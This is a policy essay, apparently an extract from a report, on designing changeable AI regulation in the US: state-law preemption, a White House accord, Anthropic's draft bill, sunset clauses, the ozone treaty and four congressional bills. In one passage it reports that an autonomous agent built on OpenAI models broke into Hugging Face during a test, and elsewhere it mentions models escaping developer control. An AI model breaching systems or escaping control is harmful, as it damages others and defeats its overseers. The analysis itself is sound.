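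Companies that enter a market early can also shape the technology. They gain political influence before their rivals and can lobby for standards that favor their own methods. A newcomer with a different approach risks being put at a disadvantage by the rules, so it copies the established companies. Other approaches may then never be properly tested, even if one of them would have been safer.

Callander's remedies include creating an independent AI agency before the industry becomes powerful, or at least deciding in advance which existing agency is in charge. He asks how finance would look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the malpractice of the 2000s instead of after it. But Coffee lists the bureau among the agencies that opponents had weakened by 2018, and the Supreme Court later struck down its director's protection from being fired by the president. An AI agency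 could lose its independence in the same way.

The industry's power does not always grow, however. Although Callander points to cryptocurrency companies, which became the largest political contributors in the 2024 US elections, Meta in 2026 withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterms, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The summer's incidents had also made stronger measures possible. thezvi thinks a power to halt a company's internal use of a model would have had no chance before them, and by October even Anthropic was proposing one. This fits Coffee's view that a scare can temporarily overcome an industry's advantages.

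### Ten years without state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Senator Ted Cruz, the provision's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

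Supporters argued that AI is a national business and that companies could not reasonably follow 50 sets of rules. Someone worried about lock-in could add that 50 legislatures acting early would make more mistakes than one, and that the bar at least had an end date.

But barring the states from acting is different from Congress doing nothing. If Congress does nothing, a state worried about a new danger can pass a law next year. With the bar, it would have had to wait until 2035 or persuade Congress to lift it, and companies that liked the restriction would have needed only one veto to keep it. The bar would also have prevented anyone, including Congress, from learning how a state frontier AI law works in practice. California passed one, SB 53, within three months of the Senate vote, and later federal proposals drew on it.

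The White House then turned to executive orders. A November 2025 draft described SB 53 as burdensome and based on a "purely speculative" suspicion of catastrophe, according to Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI preemption*. The draft also said that some state laws unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce. A December order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. By June 2026 this effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A later president could revoke the order in a day, whereas Congress would have had to repeal the ten-year bar.

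Preemption leaves a later government more options if Congress replaces state regulation with federal regulation. The June draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan paired a three-year freeze on some state laws with federal duties for large developers. The White House's legislative framework would override state laws without creating a new regulatory body, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). A later government would then have no federal AI regulator and little state experience to draw on.

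### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) compares it to the voluntary commitments President Biden obtained in 2023.

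In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding agreements with companies for the US committee on foreign investment analyzes the pact's wording. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the pact's four layers, but the only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to establish standards. PYMNTS adds that the pact has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audits. The Future of Life Institute had just criticized four of the six signatories for weakening earlier commitments.

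Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A better defense than either is that Congress could not have passed a law that quickly, and nothing in the accord prevents it from passing a stricter one later. If companies do hire outside auditors, a future regulator could learn from how the audits go.

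The accord could still narrow the choice in practice. Its closing lines say that "over time, it may make sense to codify" the steps, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. In the meantime, the largest companies would decide among themselves what counts as a good audit. If Congress later turned those standards into law, it would adopt rules the early entrants had written, much as Callander predicts. Crowell & Moring notes that regular meetings between competitors to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

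Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after the signing. Its leaders have 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to consult companies, consumers, religious groups and others and report on AI's risks and opportunities. The force can gather information without the government founding a regulator, but companies can decide what to tell it. Another order, signed on the day of the accord, gave officials 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence". If Congress adopted their wording, it could remain in the statute for decades.

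### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and accept outside evaluation. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block the model, and no other federal agency could suspend one.

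Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could block stronger regulation later. It would override several state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Stricter rules would therefore require another act of Congress. That can take a long time, as it did after the 1976 chemicals law made it hard for officials to act.

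Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement that thezvi reproduces. He said that the threshold came from Californian law and that the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse. He argued that overriding state laws is common, as with nuclear safety. He also said that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. The company would revise the language on state laws, he said, so that states could still regulate evaluators and a company's ability to shut down a model. The draft would already leave state common law on liability in place, which would preserve the route Dickinson prefers.

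Charlie Bullock, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. He thought its limits on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns might make sense to someone who didn't trust the president to use those powers responsibly. Anthropic had reason for such distrust, since it was banned from Pentagon contracts in February and its models were restricted in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

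This is a good argument for involving a judge, but not for preventing the department from updating standards for evaluators. Critics also say the threshold is too high, because none of the summer's known incidents caused close to $1 billion in damage. It is less clear that they are right about this, since a model can be blocked based on the harm it could foreseeably do. A break-in that did little damage might persuade a judge that the next one could do much more.

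### When waiting leaves the choice open

Even a small chance of losing the option to regulate later can change the result of the worked example. When the harm was 5 and replacement cost 12, waiting was better by only half a unit. Suppose a working regulator would be worth 20 units in the later period, and waiting created a 5 percent chance that the industry would block one for good. Acting early would avoid an expected loss of 1 unit, which is more than the half unit gained by waiting.

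A later government would probably know more about dangers that outsiders can test, such as a released model's ability to break into computers. It would know much less about near misses inside companies, or about models that companies use but never release, unless someone had the power to require answers. If the missing knowledge came from a disaster, the government might have strong public support but only a few weeks to decide how to use it.

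A later regulator's political freedom would depend partly on decisions others made before it was set up. It would be freer if states could still pass laws, AI companies disagreed with one another and some agency already had authority to act, and less free if Congress had overridden the states and denied federal officials the power to write rules.

American legislators are probably freer to act in December 2026 than they were in the spring of 2025, when the House voted for the ten-year ban on state AI laws. Incidents have made the dangers easier to explain, voters have changed who controls Congress, and several states have laws to learn from. Waiting kept the choice open in this case partly because the Senate rejected the ban. People who want to wait for better information therefore have their own reason to oppose long bans on state laws, even if they dislike the laws states are passing.

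## Can a regulator be designed to stay changeable?

A government that does not want to wait can set up a regulator now and try to make the regulator's mistakes easy to correct. Lawmakers can set a law to expire, delay its start until its enforcers are ready, or require regular reviews. They can also let an agency set the definitions, or set up an interim body whose members must later negotiate permanent terms. Most of these devices change who has to act. When a law is set to expire, for example, the people who want to keep it have to win a vote.

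### Sunset clauses

Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and by 1981, 36 states had one. When Common Cause, the citizens' lobby that had promoted the idea, surveyed the results in 1982, the states had reviewed about 1,500 bodies. They had closed roughly one in five, altered about one in three and renewed the rest with little or no change.

Many of the bodies closed under sunset laws were minor. Colorado's first round of reviews covered 13 bodies and closed three, including the board that licensed shorthand reporters, and the reviews cost more than the closures saved. The political scientist Richard Kearney found in 1990 that 12 of the 36 states that had passed sunset laws had repealed or suspended them.

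Texas kept its sunset law and took it more seriously than most states. A commission of legislators and members of the public, with its own staff, reviews most state agencies about every 12 years. By the early 2020s Texas had abolished about 40 agencies and merged or moved the work of about 50 more. The expiry dates are probably more useful for guaranteeing reformers a vote than for closing agencies. The bill that renews an agency usually also amends its powers, and without an expiry date reformers might never get a vote on those changes.

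The same deadline gives power to anyone who can block a renewal. In 2017 the lieutenant governor of Texas held up a routine bill extending several bodies, including the board that licenses doctors, because he wanted a special session on unrelated measures, including one on which bathrooms transgender people could use. He got the session and the medical board survived, but the bathroom measure failed. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a federal security program for high-risk chemical plants, but one senator objected to a quick vote and the program lapsed within days. Romano's proposal for expiring financial laws, which Coffee opposed, has the same weakness.

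Congress can keep funding an agency after its authorization expires, as it did with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the derivatives regulator, whose authorization ran out in 2013. This avoids an accidental closure but also removes the pressure to review the agency.

The effect of a sunset clause depends on which part of the law expires. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, the draft's override of state laws aimed at developing AI models would have expired after three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the clause the same way. The sunset did not cover the duties of AI companies, so in the fourth year they would still have had to publish safety plans and report incidents, and any that wanted to keep the override would have had to persuade Congress again.

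This is a sensible use of a sunset, because a blocked renewal would return power to the states and leave the federal rules standing. Critics still thought the override would do too much harm. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could displace three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but net-negative as written because of the override. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, objected to a three-year bar because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

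### Start dates tied to readiness

Dickinson and Frazier's sunrise clauses would delay a rule until its enforcers had enough expertise. AI rules may need something similar, because many depend on unfinished methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important duties in OpenAI's proposed federal blueprint, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Some of the blueprint's obligations also cannot start until others have produced results, though it presents them all as a list.

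The White House's Super Intelligence Force set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A developer can meet that deadline by signing a contract, but somebody will still have to work out what a good audit involves.

Fixed dates tend to slip when the technology is late. After a rail collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people in 2008, Congress gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install equipment that automatically stops a train before a crash. In 2015, a passenger train entered a curve in Philadelphia at about twice the speed limit, on a stretch of track where the equipment was not yet working, and eight people died. Later that year, most railroads were still not ready, so Congress moved the date to 2018 and allowed further extensions to 2020.

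A start date tied to readiness avoids such rushed extensions, but it lets whoever can withhold readiness delay the law. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, opened for signature in 1996, takes effect only once 44 named countries have ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. Companies' own reports would be a poor trigger for an AI law, since a company that dislikes a rule can always report that the tests need more work. In a safer design, an independent body would certify readiness, and the law would apply from a final date regardless. The Commission proposed a similar final date for the EU's high-risk requirements, though lawmakers preferred fixed dates.

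### Mandatory reviews

A mandatory review is milder than a sunset clause because the rule stays in force whatever the reviewers conclude. Reviewers can also take many years to reach a conclusion. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required the EPA to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not change it for 30 years, although evidence of harm to children at low doses kept growing. It cut the limit by 90% in 2008, after environmentalists and residents of a Missouri smelter town had sued and a judge had given the agency a deadline.

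The review duty mattered in the end because it gave the residents grounds to sue. A review duty that nobody outside the agency can enforce would probably achieve less. It also helps if the reviewers must publish their reasons, so that critics can challenge specific points, and if the agency can act on the result without going back to the legislature.

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July, meets some of these conditions. Under it, the new under secretary of commerce for AI security would review the minimum requirements for companies' safety plans at least once a year and update them where necessary. At least every two years, the under secretary would also review the thresholds that decide which models and companies the law covers, and publish the conclusion and the basis for it.

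### Definitions set by an agency

The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. After that second review, the under secretary could raise this figure and the revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. Yet the bill also requires the under secretary to set each threshold where it best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. If better algorithms allowed developers to train dangerous models with fewer operations than the threshold, the under secretary could describe the gap in a published review but could not lower the threshold to close it.

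The restriction makes the law easier for small companies to accept, because an agency that can only raise a threshold cannot extend its own reach to them. But it also prevents the agency from lowering the threshold if it turns out to be too high. The European Commission can move its own threshold in either direction, although it has not yet done so.

A legal definition can also exclude the incident that prompted it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order the shutdown of powerful AI systems. The bill covers incidents outside structured testing and systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch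 Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. If Congress passed that wording, the department might have to ask for a new law before it could respond to a similar breach.

Leaving the definition to an agency would make this easier to fix, as long as Congress does so explicitly. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so an agency that stretches a vague word to cover a new kind of AI can expect judges to decide the meaning for themselves. Its position is much stronger if the statute clearly tells it to define the term.

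### How governments tightened the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known success in changeable regulation. In this treaty, governments agreed to cut their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The first version was modest, requiring industrialized countries to halve their use of the main group, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), by the end of the 1990s.

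The founders expected to learn more, so they included two ways to change the treaty. Governments have to amend the treaty to add a new chemical, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. They can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list by making an adjustment. They try to reach consensus first, and if that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide. Under the original text, that majority also had to account for at least half of the members' consumption of the listed chemicals. An adjustment binds every member about six months after official notice, and national parliaments don't have to ratify it.

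| Adjustment agreed | Main change for industrialized countries |
|---|---|
| 1990, London | End CFCs by 2000 instead of halving them |
| 1992, Copenhagen | End CFCs by 1996, and halons (used in fire extinguishers) by 1994 |
| 1995, Vienna | End methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2010 |
| 1997, Montreal | End methyl bromide by 2005 |
| 2007, Montreal | End nearly all use of HCFCs, the first substitutes for CFCs, by 2020 instead of 2030 |

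Governments made smaller adjustments to the Montreal Protocol in 1999 and 2018. In 2016 they agreed in Kigali to add HFCs, a later group of substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals that warm the climate. This required an amendment, which is a slower process, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

The voting rule probably explains only part of the success, since governments have made adjustments by consensus. The treaty also required expert panels to report at least every four years on the science and the available substitutes, and some of their engineers came from the industries that had to change. The harm was measurable and getting worse. A handful of companies made most of the CFCs, and several could expect to profit from the replacements. DuPont, the largest, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. From 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

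The treaty was less strict where users had no good substitute. Its ban on methyl bromide allowed exemptions for critical uses, and in 2005, the year use was supposed to end, the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption.

AI is similar in some ways. A few companies build the most powerful models, and a treaty or law could list measurable quantities such as computing power. But two models trained with equal computing power can differ greatly in what they can do, whereas a ton of CFC-12 does the same damage whoever releases it. AI developers also have no obvious substitute to sell. The adjustment procedure let governments change a number quickly once they agreed on what it measured, and they have not yet agreed on that for AI.

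### Intelsat's interim terms

When Western governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites, nobody knew whether the business would be profitable. Nearly all the expertise was American. European governments wanted to take part, but they expected to have more bargaining power once their own engineers had caught up, so they insisted on interim terms. Members voted in proportion to their investment, which gave 61 percent of the votes to Comsat, a private company established under a 1962 American law. Comsat also managed the system.

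The interim agreement required the governing committee to report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, with a conference to follow within months. Members hoped to have the new terms in force by 1970. The conference opened in February 1969 but took more than two years. Governments began signing the permanent agreements in August 1971, and these took effect on 12 February 1973.

The delay did little damage because the interim terms stayed in force until the new ones replaced them. Satellites went on carrying calls and television, including pictures of the first Moon landing. The new permanent terms that came out of the talks capped any member's share of votes on the governing board at 40 percent and required Comsat to hand over management after a six-year transition.

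The United States gave up its majority because it wanted access to the other members' ground stations and traffic. A satellite link needs a ground station at each end, and most of the stations and much of the traffic were abroad. Membership had grown from 11 countries to about 80, and every member could see that the system worked. There would have been little to bargain over if the system had been worthless, and Comsat could have refused if only Americans had needed it.

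The terms were harder to change once they became permanent. They required members to consult Intelsat before setting up rival international systems that might harm it economically. The United States decided in 1984 to allow competitors, but members did not privatize Intelsat until 2001.

Other interim bodies never reach their second stage. The commission that governments created in 1996 to prepare for the nuclear test ban treaty has run a global network of monitoring stations for decades while waiting for the treaty to take effect. Its temporary legal basis did not stop it from becoming skilled enough to detect North Korea's nuclear tests, but it still cannot carry out the on-site inspections that the treaty provides for.

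An interim AI agency modeled on Intelsat would need members who each controlled something the others wanted, such as advanced chips, data centers or a large market. It would be less promising if one country held nearly all of these and expected to hold more each year, because that country would gain by postponing the second negotiation.

### Four American proposals

Congress had several AI bills to choose from by December 2026. The table compares four of them by how much each would settle in advance.

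| Proposal | Fixed by Congress | Left to the regulator | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits for large developers; a legal basis for CAISI | Licensing of auditors; voluntary standards | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Definitions of frontier model and catastrophic risk; size thresholds; time limits on emergency orders | Minimum content of safety plans; licensing of auditors; power to raise thresholds | Bars new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
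| SAFE AI Act (December draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; power to halt dangerous models; developer liability | Safety standards; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Keeps stronger laws |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Approval before a model's release | An evaluation system that uses independent organizations | Keeps stronger laws |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft in seven weeks, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. Representative Trahan's November revision would also keep stronger state laws.

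*The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that the act keeps technical standards out of the law, which is the strongest argument for it on this question. Private organizations would apply for licenses to assess the largest developers. Each would have to explain how its methods would keep up with the technology, and the under secretary would have to revoke the license if the methods became obsolete. Outdated methods could then be dropped without replacing the regulator. In practice, the under secretary might hesitate to revoke a license, because if only three organizations had one, revoking it could leave a major developer with no assessor.

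However, the statute fixes the standard those organizations would apply. Under the July text, a company's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the cost-benefit balancing that made the 1976 chemicals law so hard to use. A company that expects its model to add trillions of dollars to the economy could argue that almost any risk is acceptable. The new under secretary would need another act of Congress to replace the test with a maximum level of risk.

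The bill handles emergencies more carefully. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July version, from Rep. Trahan's office, explains that a provisional order suspending a model would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The commerce secretary could renew a final order only by finding again that the danger was imminent, and would have to justify it if the company asked for a hearing. Expiry suits this kind of power because the damage from an overreaction would end in weeks, and officials could act again if the danger continued.

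*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the July bill creates the under secretary's position in a single line of the definitions, then assigns it one rulemaking after another. Three sets of regulations are due within 180 days. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, a new official would have until 28 December to hire staff, publish draft rules, read the public's comments and finish the rules. Established agencies with thousands of employees missed many of their Dodd-Frank deadlines. The yearly reviews might correct a rushed first version, but companies would by then have built their compliance systems around it.

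The June draft was more generous to its regulator, authorizing $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, about ten times CAISI's budget. It also let CAISI pay technical experts more than ordinary civil servants. The override of state laws would have ended at about the same time as the money, so Congress would have had to decide whether to renew each at nearly the same time. Companies that wanted the override renewed would have needed votes from members who wanted CAISI funded, a little like the bargaining over Intelsat.

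The SAFE AI Act gives its regulator the most discretion. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs says the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes". Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve or require a certain level of human oversight, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They consider this the strongest of the three newest bills. Their main complaint is that most of its measures would start only 18 months after passage, although the power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost at once. A law passed in July 2027 would take full effect in January 2029, after some forecasters expect AI to have overtaken human researchers.

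The delay gives the regulator time to build the tests that the standards depend on. But because the date is fixed, the standards could take effect before the tests are ready or after the danger has arrived. Starting the reporting duties immediately and delaying only the harder standards would reduce the risk of acting too late.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Licensing is harder to revise than reporting because licenses are worth money, so their holders resist changes that would reduce that value, as taxi license holders have. But Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as formalizing what the Trump administration already does, and a statute would at least give companies something firmer to rely on than current practice.

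### Finding obsolete law with AI

Sunset clauses and reviews work only for laws that include them. *Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to deal with the rest. It defines "code rot" as the buildup of legal provisions that are outdated, unenforceable or buried under later ones. Legislators win more credit for passing new laws than for maintaining old ones, and no institution is responsible for finding such provisions. The US Code has about 33 million words. In the 1980s, the Justice Department spent two years trying to count the federal crimes in it and gave up.

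The Stanford researchers built an AI tool for searching statutes and tried it with the San Francisco City Attorney's Office. They first searched for the city's commissions, partly to build trust in the tool, and then for reports that the law required city departments to write. City lawyers and researchers reviewed the results together. The resulting ordinance was more than 350 pages long and removed about a third of the city's reporting requirements.

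Ho and colleagues warn against doing this with general-purpose AI and little supervision. A federal tool for reviewing Department of Veterans Affairs contracts valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Another tool misread housing law.

To remove dead provisions once they are found, the article also proposes "Sludge Units", which would combine many revisions into one package. Congress would then quickly vote yes or no on the package, without amendments. Congress used a similar process to close military bases, which members usually defend when they are in their own districts. Starting in 1988, independent commissions drew up five lists of closures, each of which would take effect unless Congress rejected the whole list. Congress let all five stand. The Stanford plan requires more of Congress, since a majority would have to vote for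 each package.

The plan would work best on provisions that nobody defends, such as a requirement for a report that no official reads. An outdated AI threshold might have powerful defenders, who would lobby the unit to leave it out of the package. If the unit included it anyway, members who wanted the other 300 pages might accept a change to AI policy that they would have rejected as a separate bill. Depending on who picked the contents, that could usefully bypass a narrow interest or avoid a needed debate. AI search could still help an AI regulator with the routine task of finding every rule that relies on a definition before anyone changes it.

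### The price of changeability

Businesses plan around laws, so a law that may change makes planning harder even if it never changes. Congress created a tax credit for corporate research in 1981 as a temporary measure, extended it 16 times and made it permanent in 2015. Until then, companies deciding on a ten-year research program could not count on the credit, which might expire within two years. An AI developer faces the same difficulty if it has to build a secure testing facility to meet a standard that the regulator reviews every year.

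Leaving states free to pass stronger laws also helps keep regulation changeable. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, said that inconsistent requirements fall especially hard on smaller businesses. He wants one national approach. His complaint about cost is fair, but if Congress got a single national rule wrong, the mistake would apply in every state.

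Temporary laws also invite repeated lobbying. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argued in 2006 that expiring tax provisions let legislators collect contributions from the same interests repeatedly, since each renewal gives the beneficiaries another reason to pay. The companies with the most at stake in AI regulation could afford to take part in every round of lobbying, while small charities and university researchers might manage only the first.

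A regulator's chance of survival depends heavily on how often it must be renewed. If each renewal vote has a 90 percent chance of success, a regulator that faces one every three years has a 59 percent chance of surviving all five votes in 15 years. On a 12-year cycle like that of Texas, it would face one vote in that time and have a 90 percent chance of surviving.

An expiry date can also make it harder for a regulator to hire and keep staff. An engineer with an offer from an AI company has little reason to join an office that may close in 18 months, and existing staff may start to leave before the legislature votes on renewal. Nobody has measured this effect for AI testers, but their skills are new, scarce and in demand elsewhere, so the losses could be serious even if the legislature always renewed the body. A legislature could avoid most of this by making the body permanent and letting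 particular powers or rules expire.

Democratic control is harder to judge because the devices affect it differently. A sunset clause returns a decision to elected representatives, while a power to set definitions takes it away from them. The SAFE draft would let CAISI decide how fast AI may improve, which is among the largest choices a government could make about the technology. Letting an official set that limit by regulation would allow faster changes than Congress could make, but it would also let a president who controlled that official loosen the limit for a favored company or tighten it for a critic. Congress could require the regulator to publish its reasons and wait 60 days before relaxing a limit, while letting it tighten one immediately for a short period, though this would also delay some good corrections.
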